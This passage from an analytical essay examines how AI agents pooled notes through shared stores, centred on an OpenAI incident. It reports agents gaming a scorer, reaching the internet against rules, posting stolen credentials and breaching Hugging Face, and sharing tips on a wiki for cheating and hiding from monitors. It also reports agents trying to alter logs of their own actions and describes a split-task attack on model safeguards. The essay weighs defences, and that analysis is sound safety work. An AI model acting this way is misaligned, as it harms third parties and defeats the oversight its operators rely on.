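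Other models never shared anything in Tampere, but Abrahamsson and colleagues argue that choosing one of those would not protect a company: "A model's reticence is not a safeguard; separation is." Gemini 3.7 Flash never wrote anything but used a value already in the store, so a model that leaves no notes may still read those of others. A few contributors are also enough to create a pool, since only a small minority of OpenAI's agents used the board.

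The objection that the agents in the main case were unusual is harder to dismiss. OpenAI had trained the internal model for persistence and collaboration, some safeguards were off, and many tasks were impossible. OpenAI calls this "a rare and unexpected confluence of events". In preliminary tests after the attack, it found that the instructions and software from its ordinary products could make a model over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym.

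If each agent had decided independently whether to attack, a hundredfold reduction would have left about 7 attackers instead of 700. The real effect might have been larger, because most agents joined after reading posts by others, and fewer participants would have written fewer posts. Agents running in OpenAI's ordinary products are therefore much less likely to carry out an attack like the one in July.

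However, that test measured attacks on infrastructure, not the exchange of notes. The Tampere agents ran publicly available models on easy sums and still used each other's work. The public model GPT-5.6 Sol also produced 122 of the 1,196 transcripts that OpenAI selected for METR because they mentioned the board, though some of its safeguards were off too. Persistence may also become more common, since OpenAI considers it crucial for complex tasks. The premise is well supported for reading and writing traces, but the evidence that ordinary agents would go on to attack somebody is much weaker.

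### How long the danger lasts

The argument needs only one of the second premise's two parts to be true. The first part, that files outlast the runs that write them, is hardly in doubt, since files remain until somebody deletes them. The other part, that a habit of looking for such files can persist in a model's weights, is less certain. The board returned after the wipe, but this doesn't show whether training had taught the agents to start one.

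A better objection is that harmful entries stop being useful. The answers on the German wiki were useful for a timed test and probably for little else. Credentials work only until their owner cancels them. When Hugging Face locked the agents out on 13 July, some found that their credentials had stopped working. METR describes one agent that posted this on the board to tell the others.

Methods tend to stay useful longer than answers or passwords. An agent's note on how it found a password can still help after the owner changes that password. A note that a credential no longer works also makes the pool more useful, because later agents can avoid trying it. The danger of a pool therefore depends less on its age than on whether its methods still work and whether agents keep adding to it.

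### Is the whole more capable than its members?

Experiments with equal budgets support this premise for some tasks that need several difficult discoveries. Sharing adds little on tasks that one agent can do well alone. For the OpenAI board, the only evidence is METR's judgement that agents reached milestones that a single long-lived agent could not, with no comparison against the same number of isolated agents.

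Several agents contributed steps to the attack, but agent 38148c both found working credentials and got a server to disclose private files, so a single persistent agent might have done much of it alone. OpenAI concludes more broadly that agents can combine flaws, credentials and permissions into attack routes that nobody notices when checking each weakness separately.

People can also combine models deliberately. Hammond and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Jones and colleagues in which a person splits a harmful task between a capable model that refuses such requests and a weaker one with fewer restrictions. When asked for vulnerable code, each model alone succeeded at most 3 percent of the time, but together they succeeded 43 percent of the time. This is good evidence that testing models separately for safety can miss what they can do together, but weaker evidence about pools, because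 a person planned the division of work.

The agents on the board harmed Hugging Face even though they never reached their main goal of tricking the scorer. A group can fail at its own project and still do harm along the way, especially if it tries many routes at once. The failure is evidence that the board was not an efficient organisation. More than a thousand agents spent days on a problem that existed only because they had misunderstood the scorer.

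### Harmful entries and useful ones

The OpenAI board contained attack methods, stolen access and advice on cheating. OpenAI reports that a single agent posted the credentials of 14 Hugging Face users, which it had found in a public dataset. *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that agents on the wiki shared tips for cheating, hacking and hiding their behaviour from the people monitoring them.

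Pools also spread useful and safe practices. Agents on the OpenAI board warned each other about experiments that could ruin a run, and one agent vetoed a plan to deceive a real person. In Vaid's experiments, warnings from honest agents reduced cheating. In ordinary software work, most entries would probably be harmless, like the line about the clock.

OpenAI says communications between agents are "not inherently problematic, but have the potential to create risk". It trains its models to work together through an official tool that lets an agent start a few helpers, give them subtasks and exchange information with them. In July, agents with separate tasks instead collaborated through a service that OpenAI had not meant for communication. OpenAI does not usually train its models to collaborate under such conditions.

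This is a reasonable position, but messages can be unsafe even when agents are allowed to communicate. Vaid's agents, for example, copied cheats from a record that the experimenter had given them to read. An official channel helps mainly because its operator knows where it is and can check what agents write there.

The proportion of harmful entries is also a poor measure of the danger. If NOTES contains 99 useful lines and one line with an administrator's password, the useful lines do not make the password safer. The danger also depends on what agents look for. The tasks they discussed on the OpenAI board were mostly ones that no OpenAI model had solved, so agents wanted ways around them. Agents with solvable tasks would have less reason to look for workarounds, so giving agents realistic tasks is itself a safety measure.

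Clark, who writes the newsletter *Import AI*, also worries that agents with their own channels may more easily develop misaligned goals (goals that conflict with what people want). There is some evidence for this. OpenAI found that messages from other agents had led models to deviate from their goals, and some agents justified the attack by pointing out that their peers were taking part. But for most agents, the aim of the attack was still to help with their assigned tasks, so the board more clearly affected which actions they would take than which goals they pursued.

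### Who knows about the pool?

According to OpenAI, one of its internal teams saw an agent using the first board around 26 May and noticed agents reaching the internet against the rules. A month later, responders to a security alert traced it to the board but did not stop the run. Yet when OpenAI rebuilt Artifactory in early July, the leaders responsible for detecting and handling incidents did not know about the board or how significant the agents' messages were. Tests resumed, and agents started a new board the next day.

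The fifth premise is therefore more accurate if it is about the people who can close a pool. Others may know about the pool without recognising the danger or having the authority to act. On the German wiki, a moderator noticed the agents and could delete their pages but could not stop their runs. Nolan reports that agents used the wiki for about two months and that roughly half of their accounts had names referring to OpenAI. The public did not learn about the agents until September, even though these names did little to disguise them. Axios describes volunteers finding one site after another, so other pools probably remain undiscovered.

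A defender of shared pools could reply that written traces are easier to inspect than a model's private reasoning. Investigators can read a message long after the agent that wrote it has stopped. This advantage may grow, as Nolan also reports OpenAI's finding that Astra's reasoning reveals substantially less about possible misbehaviour than its predecessor's. AI can help investigators read the traces. *How good are slop-vestigators?* tests how well agents can repeat the investigation of the German wiki. The best models recovered up to 51 percent of the original findings, and models generally did better with more time.

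But those models knew which wiki to examine. Traces are harder to inspect when investigators don't know where they are or don't have time to understand them. On a company's own systems, the messages may be a small part of a larger collection. According to METR, OpenAI's copy of the cache contained about 20 million files and folders, of which 1.2 million belonged to the board. METR's AI analysts produced well over a thousand pages about the board and the transcripts, more than the three investigators could check thoroughly.

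### Separate stores

The argument depends on all five premises, so a remedy has to make only one of them false. The most direct remedy is to stop runs from reading each other's traces. Abrahamsson and colleagues advise operators to treat every cache, temporary folder or memory service that agents share as a communication channel. Operators should give each agent its own store if they don't want agents to share, or give the group a separate, named area and record who writes there if sharing is useful.

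OpenAI has adopted a similar approach for high-risk work. It plans to run the agents' code inside virtual machines with two independent layers of network isolation, and to isolate, restrict or replace the services those machines depend on. It has removed Artifactory from its research agents' environment. The plan is based on the assumption that any single barrier may fail, so one compromised service should not give access to the others.

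The main drawback of removing shared services is that agents need some of them to work. OpenAI originally provided its own package service so that agents could install software without contacting public sites directly. This was partly a security measure, and it also made the system more reliable. An operator who removes such a service has to copy it for each run, prepare all the packages in advance, or give agents some other form of outside access, which may create a new risk.

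Separating agents also removes the benefits of a shared pool of knowledge. The coding agents at Thoughtworks could not have built one program together without a common repository. Strict separation therefore suits tests of individual capability and tasks involving dangerous skills. For ordinary teamwork, an operator can keep projects separate and let agents share information within each.

### Names and logs

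Where agents do share information, a log can record which run wrote each entry and which runs read it. If somebody finds the password in NOTES, the shop can identify the agents that saw it, check what they did, and look for copies. Abrahamsson and colleagues also suggest using cross-agent reads as an alarm, since software can easily count them in the log. The count should leave out accidental clashes, where an agent returns to a key it wrote itself.

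The software has to attach the author's identity, since an agent can sign a note with any name. It also has to keep the log where agents cannot change it. According to METR, at least a fifth of the agents it studied showed a clear interest in altering the record of their own actions. Hammond and colleagues recommend permanent identifiers for agents and logs that reveal any later change. The identifiers could also let agents build reputations, so readers could give more weight to authors whose earlier notes were correct.

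Logs are easy to produce, but somebody has to read them. In a store designed for sharing, agents routinely read each other's entries, and these reads are not suspicious in themselves. Detailed logs can also expose private information about the people the agents work for, a risk that Hammond and colleagues emphasise. Logging one store does not record what agents pass through a channel that the operator has overlooked.

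### Expiry dates and wiping

An operator can limit how much accumulates by deleting each entry after a fixed time. Suppose ten runs a day work on an invoicing bug that needs three discoveries, each run has a 10 percent chance of making each one, and runs write down everything they find. The table shows the chance that the unexpired notes contain all three discoveries at a given moment.

| Notes expire after | Runs whose notes remain | Chance that the notes hold all three discoveries |
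|---|---|---|
| Half a day | 5 | 6.9% |
| 1 day | 10 | 27.6% |
| 2 days | 20 | 67.8% |
| 5 days | 50 | 98.5% |

Expiry makes a large difference here because the agents make discoveries slowly. With a thousand runs a day, even notes that expired after half a day would almost certainly contain all three discoveries. The right time limit therefore depends on how fast the group works, and a limit that keeps one team safe may be useless for a larger team.

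Agents can also keep an entry from expiring by writing it again, as they did in Jones and Hauert's decaying store. METR reports that PHASEONE10841 posted its request for Hugging Face credentials after about 08:00 on 9 July, and that 38148c took up the search at around 09:40 the next day. A one-day limit might have deleted the original request before 38148c took it up, but other agents had already started looking by then and could have repeated it.

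Expiry removes useful notes as quickly as harmful ones. A developer might keep entries that later agents confirm, as in the design for cq, Mozilla.ai's store of agents' advice, but later agents would also confirm an exploit that works. Expiry dates suit facts that go out of date anyway, such as which version of a package to install. General lessons could last longer if a person has approved them.

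Wiping deletes the whole store and is simple to do. It makes most sense between tests, so that one test does not affect the next. If agents are already communicating, a wipe may delay them only briefly, as OpenAI found in July. It also doesn't remove copies elsewhere or habits in a model's weights. And it destroys evidence that investigators would need, unless the operator saves a copy first, as OpenAI did.

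### Human review of shared lessons

A person can read each lesson before other agents see it, as happens in both cq and the note-sharing service Soapstones. A reviewer would almost certainly spot the administrator's password and reject the entry. Other entries are harder to judge. A line such as "set this option and the test passes" might describe a proper repair or a way to cheat, and the reviewer would have to understand the test to tell which.

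Nobody could review everything that agents write. METR identified about 63,000 text messages on the OpenAI board. At one minute each, they would take more than 1,000 hours to read, or about half a year of full-time work. It is more practical to let agents keep their working notes private and send only finished lessons for review. Ten minutes of a reviewer's time is well spent on a lesson that a thousand agents will use, but if only one agent will need it, the review may take more time than the lesson saves.

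Review also causes delay. The Tampere partners exchanged their numbers in under three minutes, which would hardly be possible if a person had to approve each one. Delay would remove most of the benefit of sharing for agents working at the same time, but little of it for agents that start a week later. Review therefore suits libraries of lessons better than live teamwork. It also cannot protect against a pool that the operator does not know about.

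### Monitoring and the authority to stop

Operators can find unknown pools only by watching what agents do. OpenAI is extending automatic monitoring of its models' written reasoning and actions to training and evaluation, with the goal of covering every task in which a model has tools. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity. If staff cannot rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes, they should pause the work. OpenAI is also developing escalation rules for behaviours including unauthorised coordination between agents or runs.

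The plan is also meant to clarify who may pause or end a run. This addresses a failure in June, when responders let the run continue. OpenAI believes its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, given how openly the agents reasoned about the board. But OpenAI made this judgement after it knew what to look for, and the same monitoring may work less well on Astra and other models whose reasoning reveals less.

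False alarms are the main drawback of monitoring. If a monitor wrongly flags one run in a thousand, a test with 30,000 runs produces 30 false alarms, and each could interrupt an experiment. Staff who get used to dismissing false alarms may also dismiss a real alarm.

OpenAI also plans to train agents to resist harmful influence through unverified channels. An agent with this training might ignore a request it finds in a package cache, as some Claude Fable agents ignored the message from "Agent 006". Too much caution would make agents ignore correct notes too. Training also has to discourage the behaviour itself, not just its visible signs, or agents may learn to communicate in ways that monitors miss.

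### Telling people outside the company

Other developers cannot check their own systems for a problem they have not heard about. According to Nolan, no US law required OpenAI to disclose the wiki incident. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office within 15 days, or two days for the most severe. The European Commission confirmed that OpenAI had sent a report about the wiki but would not say when.

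OpenAI had argued that the industry lacked a standard for disclosing such incidents, and on 16 September 2026 it published a voluntary one. *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* sets out how the company will track, investigate and disclose unintended behaviour, and came with six reports on behaviour from the previous six months. Before the framework's release, Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, told Nolan that voluntary disclosure "has its limits" and that lawmakers should expand the existing transparency laws.

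A legal duty to report would apply even when reporting embarrassed the company, but it would cover only incidents the company had noticed and recognised as serious. Lawmakers would also have to define "serious". If they included every case of one agent reading what another had left, regulators would receive thousands of reports about harmless notes, but if they included only completed attacks, the first warning might come too late. The OpenAI board, for example, existed for about two months before agents used its successor to attack Hugging Face.
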